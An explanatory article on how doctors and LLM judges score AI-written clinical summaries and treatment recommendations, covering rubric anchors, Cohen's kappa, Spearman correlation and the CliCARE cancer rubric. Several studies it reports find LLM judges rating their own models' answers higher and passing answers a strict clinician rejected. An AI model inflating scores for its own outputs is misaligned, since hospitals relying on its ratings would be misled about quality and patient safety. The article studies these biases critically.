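# Expert rubrics for judging clinical summaries and treatment recommendations written by language models

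## What doctors score, and how their agreement is measured

Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read a patient's file and write about it. Hospitals mostly want two kinds of text from them. A clinical summary condenses the record of the patient's diagnosis, operations, drugs and test results, and the order of events. A clinical recommendation proposes what to do next, such as another scan, a lower dose or a referral. LLMs are appealing because someone has to read the patient's chart before the consultation starts, and one in five patients arrives at hospital with a chart about as long as *Moby-Dick*, according to *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025).

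Before a hospital relies on clinical summaries and treatment recommendations written by a language model, it needs to know how good they are, and the usual method is to ask doctors. These doctors, called raters, use a scoring guide called a rubric, which lists the qualities to judge separately (the dimensions) and gives a scale for each. Better rubrics also describe what a text must look like to earn a given score. Depending on the wording, the same text can be rated nearly perfect under one rubric and unacceptable under another, even if no rater misreads it.

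### Looking back and looking forward

In *CliCARE*, a system for cancer records, Li, Liang and colleagues (2025) call the summary "retrospective" and the recommendation "prospective". A summary describes what has already happened, so a rater can check it against the patient's record. If it puts an operation in March, the record either shows one in March or doesn't, and two careful raters with enough time should reach the same verdict. The record can also show whether a recommendation rests on true facts, but whether the advice is good depends on treatment guidelines, the drug's label and judgement, so two competent oncologists may differ.

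A discharge summary, which a hospital doctor writes when a patient goes home, combines a summary of the stay with a plan for afterwards. Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, took 200 admissions from MIMIC-III, a research archive of hospital records. They had a language model split the doctors' discharge summaries into 33,522 single facts and look for support for each one in the notes from earlier in the stay. It found support for only 18.8%. The rest may be decisions from the last day, follow-up plans, things the patient said, or the doctor's own inferences. When two LLMs wrote discharge summaries from the same notes, 65.4% and 63.5% of their facts had support.

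The 18.8% includes only facts that some portion of the notes supported in full, so a looser test would raise it. Still, most of what a doctor puts in a discharge summary apparently doesn't come from the notes. A rater who compares an LLM's draft with the doctor's version will therefore mark the LLM down for leaving out facts it was never given.

### An invented patient

In an invented case, a woman is having adjuvant trastuzumab, meaning treatment after surgery to lower the risk of relapse, for HER2-positive breast cancer. The tumour cells in this cancer carry too much HER2, a growth protein that the drug targets. Trastuzumab can weaken the heart, so her doctors track her left ventricular ejection fraction (LVEF), the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. Her LVEF was 62% before treatment and 48% on her latest echocardiogram. Her tumour measured 2.4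 cm.

An LLM reads the record and writes a summary and a recommendation. The summary is fluent and gets the diagnosis, the operation and the drug right. It gives the tumour as 2.1 cm and leaves out the fall in LVEF. The recommendation is "continue trastuzumab, follow up as appropriate".

Under the FDA's current US label for Herceptin, dated May 2026, doctors withhold the drug for at least four weeks if LVEF falls 16 percentage points or more from its value before treatment, or if it falls 10 points or more to a level below the hospital's limit of normal. This patient's 14-point drop meets only the second rule, assuming her hospital sets the limit at 50%, the figure for normal that the label uses when describing how trial patients recovered. Her doctors would then repeat the measurement every four weeks. They could restart the drug if, within four to eight weeks, her LVEF returned to normal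 limits and was no more than 15 points below its value before treatment, which in her case would take a recovery of two points. If it stayed low beyond eight weeks, she would stop the drug permanently.

The boxed warning on the same label more bluntly calls for discontinuing the drug in adjuvant patients after a clinically significant decrease in heart function, and for withholding it only in metastatic disease. Continuing the drug would be wrong under either instruction.

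The omission is dangerous because the fall in LVEF is the one fact in the record that changes what her doctor should do this month. Her infusions are three weeks apart, and a doctor who had read only the summary would go ahead with the next one. The wrong tumour size doesn't affect her treatment, since 2.4 cm and 2.1 cm are both in category T2 (over 2 cm and up to 5 cm). If the model had written 1.9 cm, only 2 mm less, the tumour would have been classed as T1 and the error might have mattered. The severity of an error therefore depends on how the fact affects the patient's treatment, and the size of the numerical mistake is a poor guide to it.

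### Four dimensions

Li and colleagues score both kinds of text on four dimensions, versions of which appear in many other rubrics. Raters check whether the statements are true (factual accuracy), whether anything important is missing (completeness), whether a careful specialist would stand behind the conclusions (clinical soundness), and whether a reader could take a specific action based on them (actionability).

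The invented summary contains one false statement, the 2.1 cm measurement, which is harmless. Its dangerous error is that it omits any mention of the heart. A rater who checks each sentence for accuracy will find the measurement error but miss the omission. The omission counts under completeness, but a rater will notice it only with the record open, because the summary reads well without it.

The recommendation fails on soundness, for the reasons in the drug label. Its actionability is harder to score. "Follow up as appropriate" names no test or date, whereas a usable version would tell the doctor to hold the next dose and repeat the echocardiogram in four weeks. But "continue trastuzumab" is an instruction anyone can carry out, which is a problem because it is wrong. This mix makes the recommendation hard to score with a rubric that combines soundness and actionability into one "usefulness"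 score.

Studies also define types of error differently. A fabrication is something the model made up, while a falsification distorts something in the record, as the wrong tumour size of 2.1 cm does. In *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, a review of 142 studies, Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024) also count the omission of critical details as falsification. That puts the missing LVEF in the same category as the wrong tumour size. The two are better kept apart, because a rater finds a wrong value by checking the summary's statements against the record, and an omission by checking the record for details the summary lacks.

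### Why counting shared words does not work

A computer can score a summary much more cheaply than a doctor can, by comparing it with one that a person wrote. In *ROUGE* (2004), Chin-Yew Lin proposed measures that count the words, or runs of words, that a machine-written summary shares with an "ideal" human one. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. Scores run from 0 to 1. A related measure, BLEU, was developed for machine translation.

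Suppose the human summary of the invented patient contains the six-word line "LVEF fell from 62% to 48%". The machine-written line "LVEF rose from 48% to 62%" is false but shares five of those words, so its ROUGE-1 recall (the share of the human text's words that appear in the machine's) is 0.83. The line "ejection fraction 62% before treatment, now 48%" is true but shares only two, so its recall is 0.33. ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, is zero for both. In a summary of a few hundred words, omitting the line would lower the score about as much as rephrasing any other line of that length.

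*ReEvalMed* (2025), a study of radiology reports, notes that good BLEU and ROUGE-L scores do not indicate clinical reliability. A survey from the same year, *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, reports that overlap measures correlate only weakly with factuality. Dua and colleagues found that, in their discharge summaries, ROUGE-L tracked agreement on facts that had no support in the notes more closely than agreement on facts that did. Tuning a model to raise its ROUGE-L score could therefore reward lucky guesses about what the doctor would write.

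*Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries*, published in March 2026, compared expert ratings of summaries from six models with ROUGE and similar scores. It concluded that automatic metrics suit the task poorly, partly because no perfect summary existed for each record. The summaries had to be compared with the source text instead, which any short summary will match badly. Yet the models' average ROUGE scores agreed fairly well with the expert ratings. The three models with the lowest ROUGE-1 scores (0.29, 0.32 and 0.34) also had the three lowest expert ratings for completeness (2.30, 2.57 and 3.17), in the same order. Averaged over many texts, word overlap may therefore separate stronger models from weaker ones, but it can't show whether a particular summary has left out something important. Some researchers use both methods, as in *Fine-tuning a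 local LLaMA-3 large language model*, a project on radiation oncology letters that paired ROUGE with ratings from five physicians.

### Scales, anchors and LLM judges

Most raters use a Likert scale, an ordered scale that in medicine usually runs from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The numbers mean little without anchors, which are written descriptions of what a text must look like to get each score.

Tam and colleagues argue that raters should have a definition for every option on the scale, but the published studies they cite vary in whether they provide one. In one study, raters scored satisfaction from 1 ("dissatisfied with the experience") to 10 ("very satisfied"), with no definitions for the numbers between. Another study's scale, for whether a chatbot gives the same answer twice, had definitions for all four points, from answers that differ only in wording to answers that contradict each other.

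Two doctors rating the completeness of the invented summary from 1 to 5, with no anchors, could reasonably give it very different scores. One might give it a 4 because it includes nearly every item in the record, while the other gives it a 1 because of the item it leaves out. An anchor that assigns the lowest score to any omission that would change treatment should bring their scores closer together. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* describes anchored rubrics as what clinicians typically use. That may be closer to good practice than to common practice, as Tam and colleagues found that only a limited number of studies reported giving their raters a checklist.

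Doctors' time is expensive, so many researchers now use an LLM judge, a language model that scores texts in place of a human rater. The judge receives the text along with a rubric or a reference answer, and either returns a score or picks the better of two texts. Researchers often instruct it to quote evidence for its decision. Whether it can be trusted depends on how well its scores match those of doctors, which depends in turn on how well doctors agree with each other.

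### Measuring agreement

Agreement between raters is called inter-rater reliability, and four measures of it are common. Percent agreement is the share of texts to which two raters gave the same score. It is easy to understand but can be misleadingly high, because two raters who score almost every text as "fine" will agree most of the time, even if they haven't read the texts.

Cohen's kappa corrects for that. It takes the agreement the raters reached beyond what chance would produce and divides it by the most they could have reached beyond chance:

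κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two doctors might each label two batches of 100 summaries as safe or unsafe, one mixed and one in which nearly every summary is safe. In each batch they disagree on 14 summaries, with each doctor calling 7 of those safe and the other 7 unsafe.

| | Mixed batch | Mostly safe batch |
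|---|---|---|
| Both say safe | 43 | 80 |
| Both say unsafe | 43 | 6 |
| They differ | 14 | 14 |
| Percent agreement | 86% | 86% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 77% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.72 | 0.38 |

In the second batch each doctor calls 87 of the 100 summaries safe. If they assigned those labels at random, both would say "safe" 0.87 × 0.87 of the time and both would say "unsafe" 0.13 × 0.13 of the time, so they would agree about 77% of the time. They actually agreed on 86 summaries, which gives a kappa of (0.86 − 0.774) / (1 − 0.774), or 0.38. This low figure reflects real disagreement about which summaries are unsafe, since at least one doctor saw a danger in 20 summaries but both did in only 6.

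Cohen's kappa compares two raters at a time. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It handles any number of raters and missing scores, and it can treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is for numerical scores and estimates how much of their variation comes from real differences between the texts rather than from differences between the raters. It has several forms, and the form for the average of a whole panel gives a higher figure than the form for a single rater.

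### Ten German physicians

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, July 2026) shows how the chance correction affects real doctors' agreement scores. Five LLMs answered exam-style questions, each with a single gap to fill. A typical question asks what triggers two-thirds of cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, and the answer is previous infections. The marking task was very simple. Physicians saw a reference answer and marked each LLM's answer correct or incorrect, and they could abstain if the question was outside their expertise.

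All ten physicians independently marked answers to the same 200 questions. Pairs of physicians agreed on an average of 80.1% to 89.1% of answers, depending on which LLM had written them. Kappa was only 0.555 to 0.656, and its mean of 0.612 is on the border between "moderate" and "substantial" agreement by the customary labels.

The gap between raw agreement and kappa is widest for the model with the worst answers, Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. It got only 13.6% of these questions right, so physicians who marked nearly everything incorrect would agree nearly all the time. Physicians had the highest raw agreement in the study on its answers, 89.1%, with a kappa of 0.618. On answers from the larger Gemma 3 27B, raw agreement was lower (82.9%) but kappa was higher (0.656). Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives roughly 71% for the small model and roughly 50% for the large one.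 These figures are approximate because the published results average over 45 pairs of physicians, but the difference between them explains why the small model had higher raw agreement and a lower kappa.

Critics of kappa argue that it unfairly discounts doctors' agreement when a model does badly, since two doctors who both call a wrong answer wrong are right, not lucky. A variant called PABAK addresses this by fixing chance agreement at 50% whenever there are two options. On the German data, PABAK averages 0.682, which is higher than kappa's 0.612 but still lower than "80 to 89% agreement" suggests. Kappa is probably more useful for clinical summaries, because dangerous errors are rare in decent summaries and the question is whether doctors spot the same ones.

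The physicians also rated each question easy, medium or hard, but their agreement was not far above chance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.208). The correctness labels came with written definitions and worked examples, while the difficulty scale had neither, so physicians went by their own impression. The low agreement is consistent with definitions and examples making a difference, but this isn't a clean test, since a neurologist and a paediatrician may find different questions hard.

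Philipp and colleagues then gave the same marking task to nine LLM judges. Measured against the physicians' majority verdict, the best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a kappa of 0.694 and the weakest reached 0.327. The comparable figure for one physician against the majority of the other nine was 0.709, so a good LLM judge came close to an average member of the panel. But the LLM judges showed two tendencies that the physicians lacked. Of the five models that both wrote and judged answers, four rated their own answers 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points higher than models from other families did, which could bias a hospital's choice of vendor if it used one vendor's model as the judge. The LLM judges also rarely abstained. Seven of the nine did so in about half a percent of cases or fewer, and two of the strongest never did.

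All of this concerns answers a few words long. Doctors will probably find it harder to agree on a page of prose about a cancer patient, and harder still to agree on a treatment plan.

### What most studies leave out

Few published evaluations report a kappa. Of the 142 studies in Tam and colleagues' review, which runs to February 2024, five used Cohen's kappa and three used the ICC. In most studies, raters assessed 100 outputs or fewer. Studies of clinical decision support, where a bad answer can most directly hurt someone, had the smallest panels, with a median of two raters, and assessed a median of only 22 outputs. Forty-one studies reported that raters were blinded to whether a person or a machine wrote the text, 20 reported that they were not, and 80 gave no information. It was also unclear whether the raters had received adequate training.

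*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* lists the gaps in the review as missing sample-size calculations, too little detail about the number of evaluators, and inadequate training. Without a sample-size calculation, a study may be too small to catch rare but serious errors. Suppose a model leaves out something as serious as the fall in LVEF in one summary out of fifty. A study of 22 summaries then has a 64% chance of containing no such case, and even skilled, well-trained raters could honestly report that the model is safe. With 130 summaries, that chance drops to about 7%.

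The figure of 130 is the minimum that Tam and colleagues recommend for clinical decision support, along with a panel of six raters for clinical applications. The same critics object that these recommendations follow patterns in the literature and have no statistical grounding, which is fair, since they come from the 75th percentile of what earlier studies did. Tam and colleagues also want raters to train together, score a first batch, discuss their disagreements, revise the guidelines and repeat until they reach, for example, a kappa of 0.7. The ten German physicians, at 0.612, would have needed another round. This process should make scores more consistent, but it also makes the final kappa harder to interpret, because raters who have learned to agree with one another may not agree with doctors at another hospital.

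## CliCARE: a four-dimension cancer rubric and a comparison of eight models

The four dimensions of accuracy, completeness, soundness and actionability come from the evaluation of CliCARE, which Li and colleagues posted online in July 2025. Most of them work at Northeastern University in Shenyang, China, and one works at Liaoning Cancer Hospital. CliCARE prepares a cancer patient's record for an LLM. The hospital's records average about 5,700 words and the longest has nearly 22,000, so a small language model first picks out the most informative sentences from the older notes and leaves the newest note whole. CliCARE then turns the diagnoses, treatments and test results into a temporal knowledge graph, a network of linked, dated facts. It compares this history with treatment paths from clinical guidelines, and an LLM reorders the closest matches by clinical plausibility. Finally, an LLM uses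 the condensed history and the matching guideline steps to write a clinical summary and recommendation.

Li and colleagues tested the system on two collections of 2,000 patients each. CancerEHR contains Chinese-language records from Liaoning Cancer Hospital. Its most common diagnosis is breast cancer, with 491 patients. MIMIC-Cancer contains English-language records of cancer patients from MIMIC-IV, a public research archive.

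### The rubric

Li and colleagues designed the rubric with senior oncologists. Each dimension runs from 1 to 5, with anchors for 5, 3 and 1. In paraphrase they are:

| Dimension | 5 | 3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | All key information is correct | Errors in non-critical information, or deviations that don't affect treatment or safety | Any major error that could affect treatment or safety |
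| Completeness and thoroughness | Covers every critical aspect and key data item, and adds important potential risks | Covers most core content but omits minor details or mishandles the odd piece of data | Seriously lacks core content, or seriously omits or misunderstands key data |
| Clinical soundness | All conclusions and advice are safe, show a senior expert's caution and rest on recognised guidelines | Core advice is reasonable, but some minor suggestions are odd or some advice lacks clear evidence | Any advice that could endanger the patient, clearly defies clinical common sense or rests on a misquotation |
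| Actionability and relevance | A measurable, personal plan aimed at the most urgent problems | Some usable advice, but key parts are too general or mixed with history that doesn't bear on the next steps | No guiding value, or no connection with the patient's main problem |

The accuracy anchors score errors by severity, whereas some other rubrics count them. A summary with ten errors can still get a 3 if none of them affects treatment or safety. A single error that could affect either one results in a 1, however good the rest of the summary is. The soundness anchors work the same way, since "any" unsafe recommendation is enough for the lowest score.

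This is useful to a hospital because a 1 for accuracy means that the text could harm a patient, which a count of errors can't show. But it leaves the hardest judgement to the rater, who has to find the error and then work out what a doctor who trusted the text would do differently. Suppose the summary of the invented breast cancer patient had given her tumour as 1.9 cm, where the record has 2.4 cm. One oncologist might reason that tumour size helps to decide how much chemotherapy a patient needs, and give a 1. Another might reason that her treatment is already under way and nobody will change it because of this number, and give a 3. Both have spotted the same mistake, but nobody could tell from the scores alone whether they disagreed about the fact or about its importance.

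An LLM judge has to make the same decision, and researchers have barely tested whether it can. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 49 studies in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, none of which tested how well a judge's scores reflect the severity of errors.

### Scoring the invented patient

The invented summary gives the tumour as 2.1 cm and leaves out the fall in LVEF, the measure of heart function, from 62% to 48%. The recommendation is "continue trastuzumab, follow up as appropriate". A literal reading of the anchors gives these scores:

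| Dimension | Summary | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 1 | 1 |
| Clinical soundness | 5, or not applicable | 1 |
| Actionability | 3 at best | 1, perhaps 3 |

The summary gets a 3 for accuracy because the wrong tumour size doesn't change her treatment, but a 1 for completeness because the LVEF is plainly key data. The severity wording under accuracy therefore protects the patient only if readers also see the completeness score.

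The recommendation earns a 5 for accuracy because it states almost no facts that could be wrong. It fails on soundness because continuing the drug could damage her heart. On actionability, "follow up as appropriate" is general enough to fit a 3, but the anchor for 1 also covers advice unrelated to the patient's main problem, which is her heart. "Continue trastuzumab" gets no credit for being a clear instruction, because the dimension covers relevance as well as clarity. Including relevance is a strength of the wording, although it means that the same bad advice loses marks under both soundness and actionability.

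Li and colleagues used all four dimensions for both summaries and recommendations, which makes the summary's scores for soundness and actionability awkward. The invented summary gives no advice, safe or unsafe, so a strict reader could give it a 5 for soundness or decline to score it. Actionability is a worse fit because, under the anchor for 3, history that doesn't bear on the next steps is a fault, and a summary consists of history. Even a perfect summary would be unlikely to earn a 5, which requires an action plan.

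### Where the wording is loose

The rubric doesn't describe a score of 2 or 4. Under accuracy, the meaning of these scores is unclear because an error either could affect treatment or couldn't. A rater might give a 2 when unsure about an error's consequences and a 4 when there is only one trivial slip, but another rater could reasonably do neither. The gap is more serious under completeness. A summary that omitted the patient's blood pressure tablets would be missing more than a "minor detail" but wouldn't "seriously" lack core content. It belongs around 2, which each rater has to define.

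The accuracy anchors for 5 and 3 also overlap. A summary whose only error is the date of a routine blood test fits both the anchor for 5, because all of its key information is correct, and the anchor for 3, because it contains an error in non-critical information.

Completeness overlaps with accuracy too, because its anchor for 1 includes misunderstanding key data. Suppose the summary had mentioned the heart but reported the latest LVEF as 62%. It would score 1 for accuracy, because the factual error could affect treatment, and 1 for completeness, because the error is a misunderstanding of key data. If the recommendation then relied on the false figure, it would score 1 for soundness, because it would rest on a misquotation. One wrong number would produce the lowest score on three dimensions, and a developer might look for three separate faults.

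The completeness anchor for 5 has a different problem. A summary that reported everything important in the record would still fall short of a 5, because it must also "insightfully" add potential risks. For the invented patient, it could warn that more trastuzumab may lead to heart failure. Her doctor would welcome the warning, but it is an inference from the record rather than a summary of it. Rewarding inference in a summary can encourage speculation, and the rubric has no separate penalty for a risk that is merely far-fetched.

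### What the oncologists were shown

The oncologists don't seem to have used this rubric, as the description of their questionnaire in the appendix of the 2025 version doesn't mention scoring accuracy, completeness, soundness or actionability. For each case, the questionnaire showed them the patient's complete record from CancerEHR, a reference summary and recommendation, and anonymised outputs from eight models. They compared the outputs with each other and with the reference, and gave each model an overall score from 1 ("Very Poor") to 5 ("Very Good"). They then compared the summaries and the recommendations separately.

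Much of this design is good. With the full record available, an oncologist could catch an omission such as the missing LVEF, and a reference that mentioned the heart would make the omission hard to overlook. Seeing all eight outputs together helps an oncologist apply the same strictness to each, and hiding the models' names removes one source of favouritism. But the design requires a lot of reading. For each patient, an oncologist reads a record of several thousand words, the reference, eight summaries and eight recommendations, then gives 24 scores, three for each model.

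The reference is a possible source of bias. A model's output could be rated lower for including something missing from the reference, or for recommending a different but equally good treatment. It is also unclear who wrote the reference. The questionnaire's description attributes it, under the name "label", to human experts. But another appendix, headed "PROMPT OF Answer Label GENERATION", reproduces an LLM prompt for CliPAGE, apparently an earlier name for CliCARE. The heading may just be carelessly worded, but if an LLM did help to draft the references, outputs from a similar system would have had an advantage.

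### What the comparison with doctors validates

The LLM judges scored the four dimensions. Li and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.7 between the judges' ratings and the doctors', which they present as evidence that the judges can stand in for experts. But the doctors gave a general impression of each summary and recommendation, on a scale with no descriptions beyond "Very Poor" and "Very Good", while the judges scored anchored dimensions.

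The comparison still supports the modest conclusion that oncologists tended to like the texts the judges rated highly. One could argue that the oncologists' independent impressions are a better test than rubric scores, because they aren't affected by the rubric's flaws. However, the comparison can't show whether the judges apply the accuracy anchors as a doctor would, or whether the summaries they give a 1 for completeness are the ones with dangerous omissions. It also can't show whether two oncologists using the rubric would agree. The claim of validation therefore covers only the judges' total scores, and doctors have not tested the rubric itself.

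Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients*, ran into the same problem and were open about it. All five work for Careology, a company whose app lets cancer patients record symptoms, medicines, vital signs, mood and journal entries between appointments. Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from Anthropic, turned these entries into summaries for clinicians. Nineteen participants, among them oncology clinicians and physiotherapists at Guy's and St Thomas' Hospital in London, read the summaries, checked them against the patients' data and scored them from 1 to 5. Meanwhile an LLM from Mistral judged 103 summaries on scales from 0 to 1. The overlap between the two sets of criteria was small:

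| | Clinicians | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| In both | Completeness, faithfulness | Completeness, faithfulness |
| In one only | Accuracy, clarity, clinical relevance, freedom from bias, overall quality | Readability, helpfulness, professional style, toxicity, FactScore (a measure of factual precision) |

Ahmad and colleagues concluded that a direct numerical comparison was not feasible. Even criteria with the same name measured different things. For clinicians, completeness meant that the summary included all clinically relevant details. The judge's average for completeness was 0.860, with some scores of zero. The team found that most of the low scores came from summaries that didn't repeat the patient's name after the first sentence. The prompt had told the model to name the patient in every sentence, so the judge was counting a failure to follow instructions as missing information.

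The judge's scores also didn't reflect how serious the errors were. It gave 0.75 for faithfulness to a summary with the wrong body weight and to one that listed a chemotherapy appointment as upcoming after the patient had attended it. It gave the same score to a summary that dated an assessment to 21 November, marking it down because the data had 21 November 2025, which looks like the same day. Under CliCARE's accuracy anchors, the date would be harmless, while the chemotherapy error could plausibly score a 1. The wrong weight could also matter, since doctors calculate many chemotherapy doses from body size.

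The clinicians in Ahmad and colleagues' study gave high scores, with no ratings of 1 or 2 on the individual criteria. Their comments show, however, that the overall quality score fell to 2 where they saw a dosing error, although the other scores were decent. Ahmad and colleagues traced the dosing complaints to medication data that the model had never received. These low scores show that an overall impression can reflect a danger that the separate dimensions mostly miss, which is a reason to doubt that CliCARE's doctors and judges were measuring the same thing. The clinicians' faithfulness criterion also allowed no unsupported inference beyond the data, so an added sentence about risk, which CliCARE's rubric requires for a 5 in completeness, could lower a summary's score in this study.

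Giving doctors and LLM judges the same task isn't especially difficult. In *Beyond the Individual* (2026), a study of clinical intake notes written by LLMs, licensed physicians scored 150 outputs from each of two datasets with the same rubrics as the LLM judge. On one dataset, the correlation between their scores and the judge's ranged from 0.664 for one set of criteria to 0.862 for another. Developers can use this difference to see where the judge needs closer supervision, which they couldn't tell from a single figure for a whole text.

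### The judging panel

CliCARE's judges are GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google. LLM judges are known to favour answers in certain positions, longer answers and their own answers. Li and colleagues tried to limit these biases by averaging the three models' scores and shuffling the order of the texts.

All three judges were also among the models being compared, so each may have scored its own summaries too high. Averaging the judges' scores should reduce this effect. If Gemini gives its own summaries one point too many and the other two judges are fair, the average rises by only a third of a point. The results for DeepSeek-R1, which was not a judge, are also somewhat reassuring. With CliCARE, its summaries of the CancerEHR records averaged 4.946, just behind Gemini (4.976) and ahead of GPT-4.1 (4.690) and Claude (3.893). Self-preference may have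 affected some scores, but it can't have dominated the ranking.

Averaging does not remove errors that the judges share. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four LLM judges with two clinicians on 50 items, using the same criterion and materials. The judges tended to be more lenient than the stricter clinician. When two of four votes were enough to pass an answer, the panel passed 16 answers that this clinician had rejected, and GPT-5.5 alone passed 17. Requiring all four votes roughly halved the panel's number and raised kappa, the chance-corrected measure of agreement, from 0.30 to 0.56, but Grok alone reached 0.55. With only 50 items, the margins of error are wide and the exact ranking of these methods means little. Still, a stricter passing rule seems to have helped more than extra judges did, and averaging adds judges without making the rule strict.

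In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 US physicians and three LLM judges compared the same pairs of anonymised answers to medical questions, mostly real ones from doctors. The answers came from the same three LLMs and from OpenEvidence, a specialised tool for clinicians whose maker also supplied the real questions. The LLM judges generally agreed with the physicians on which tool was best but ranked the others differently. GPT-5.5 strongly preferred its own answers. Its rankings had an average correlation of -0.200 with the physicians', compared with 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Combining the judges gave a correlation of -0.067, or roughly no relationship.

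These correlations are less alarming than they look because each one concerns the order of only four tools, so a couple of swapped places can change it a lot. They provide little evidence of how well a judge would score hundreds of individual texts. The finding still raises a concern about CliCARE's design, because it shows that a panel can do worse than its best member.

### What a correlation of 0.7 can hide

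Li and colleagues measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ (rho). Each rater's scores put the texts in order from worst to best, and ρ measures how similar the two orders are. It is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and -1 if one is the reverse of the other. If no two texts have the same score, there is a convenient formula:

ρ = 1 - 6Σd² / (n(n² - 1))

Here n is the number of texts and d is the difference between a text's rank in one order and its rank in the other. Li and colleagues compared the panel's scores with the mean of the three doctors' scores, and they describe values between 0.6 and 0.8 as strong. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found that, where researchers had compared LLM judges with experts, the two often agreed moderately to strongly, although reliability varied substantially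 between tasks.

Because ρ depends only on order, it ignores any constant difference between the raters. Suppose a judge gives every text exactly one point more than the doctors do:

| Text | Doctors' score | Judge's score | Rank in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Every d is zero, so ρ is 1. Yet the doctors and the judge never give the same score, and Cohen's kappa is -0.23, which is worse than chance. If a hospital accepted any text with a score of 3 or more, the doctors would accept C and D, and the judge would also accept B. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* warns about judges that are always a bit too generous, which ρ can't detect.

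*MedCaseAgent* (2026), an evaluation of AI-written case reports on rare diseases, paired 30 clinician assessments with an LLM judge's assessments of the same outputs under a shared rubric. It reports correlations, but also a weighted kappa and an intraclass correlation for absolute agreement, both of which fall when one rater is consistently more generous. Its simpler measure is much too loose because it counts two scores as agreeing if they are within two points of each other, so on a 1-to-5 scale a 3 would agree with every possible score.

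Ties cause a different problem. Doctors who score from 1 to 5 will give many texts the same score, and the convenient formula is wrong when that happens. Suppose there are ten texts. The doctors give text A a 1 and the other nine a 5, while the judge gives text B a 1 and the other nine a 5. They completely disagree about which text is dangerous. The nine texts with a 5 share the average of ranks 2 to 10, which is 6. Text A therefore has rank 1 for the doctors and 6 for the judge, and text B has the reverse, so Σd² = 25 + 25 = 50. The formula gives

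ρ = 1 - (6 × 50) / (10 × 99) = 0.70

When there are ties, the correct method is to calculate an ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of ranks, which gives -0.11. The formula gave a "strong" correlation even though the one bad text was missed.

The match with CliCARE's figure is a coincidence and doesn't show that the figure is wrong. The 2025 appendix describes the correct method, then prints the convenient formula as if the two were equivalent. Li and colleagues probably got the right number, since most statistical software handles ties properly and averaging over several raters breaks up many of them. But the published version from March 2026 keeps only the formula, so readers can't confirm which calculation produced the 0.7.

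I think the more important limitation is the mixture of models. If the doctors rated outputs from both weak and strong models, a judge could reach a high ρ just by telling the two groups apart. Imagine that half the texts come from weak models and half from strong ones, and that every strong text is better than every weak one. A judge always recognises which group a text belongs to but orders the texts within each group at random. With many texts and no ties, ρ comes out at about 0.75. (The gap between the groups accounts for three quarters of the variation in ranks, and the judge gets all of that right and none of the rest.)

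The eight models in CliCARE's results split in much this way, with four small models that researchers can run on their own machines and four large commercial or general-purpose ones. Li and colleagues don't list which eight models the doctors compared, but if they were these eight, a ρ of 0.7 is no evidence that the judges can find the one dangerous summary among several good ones. *Beyond correlation* (2024) points out that a single correlation between human and machine scores can hide important discrepancies. Reporting ρ separately for each model would have been an easy way to check for them.

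The precision of the 0.7 is also unclear, because neither version reports how many texts the doctors rated, only that they were a random sample of outputs from eight models. The 95% confidence interval would be roughly 0.45 to 0.85 with 30 texts and about 0.62 to 0.77 with 200. These calculations treat every text as independent, but outputs about the same patient are not, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

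### The scores

The panel's scores for clinical summaries are below. In standard retrieval, the model received passages that a search had picked from the available material, without CliCARE's graph or guideline matching.

| Model (year) | CancerEHR, standard | CancerEHR, CliCARE | MIMIC-Cancer, standard | MIMIC-Cancer, CliCARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (2023) | 1.120 | 1.407 | 2.505 | 2.575 |
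| Mistral 7B Instruct (2023) | 1.054 | 1.274 | 2.183 | 2.231 |
| BioMistral 7B (2024) | 1.161 | 1.548 | 2.785 | 2.903 |
| Qwen3 8B (2025) | 1.485 | 3.173 | 2.475 | 2.575 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 2.735 | 4.976 | 3.563 | 4.398 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 2.667 | 4.690 | 4.419 | 4.737 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 2.667 | 4.946 | 4.016 | 4.409 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 2.417 | 3.893 | 3.898 | 4.183 |

All of these models are now old. In 2026, Feng and colleagues compared GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, which come from the same three American companies. The table is therefore better evidence about CliCARE's method than about which model a hospital should choose.

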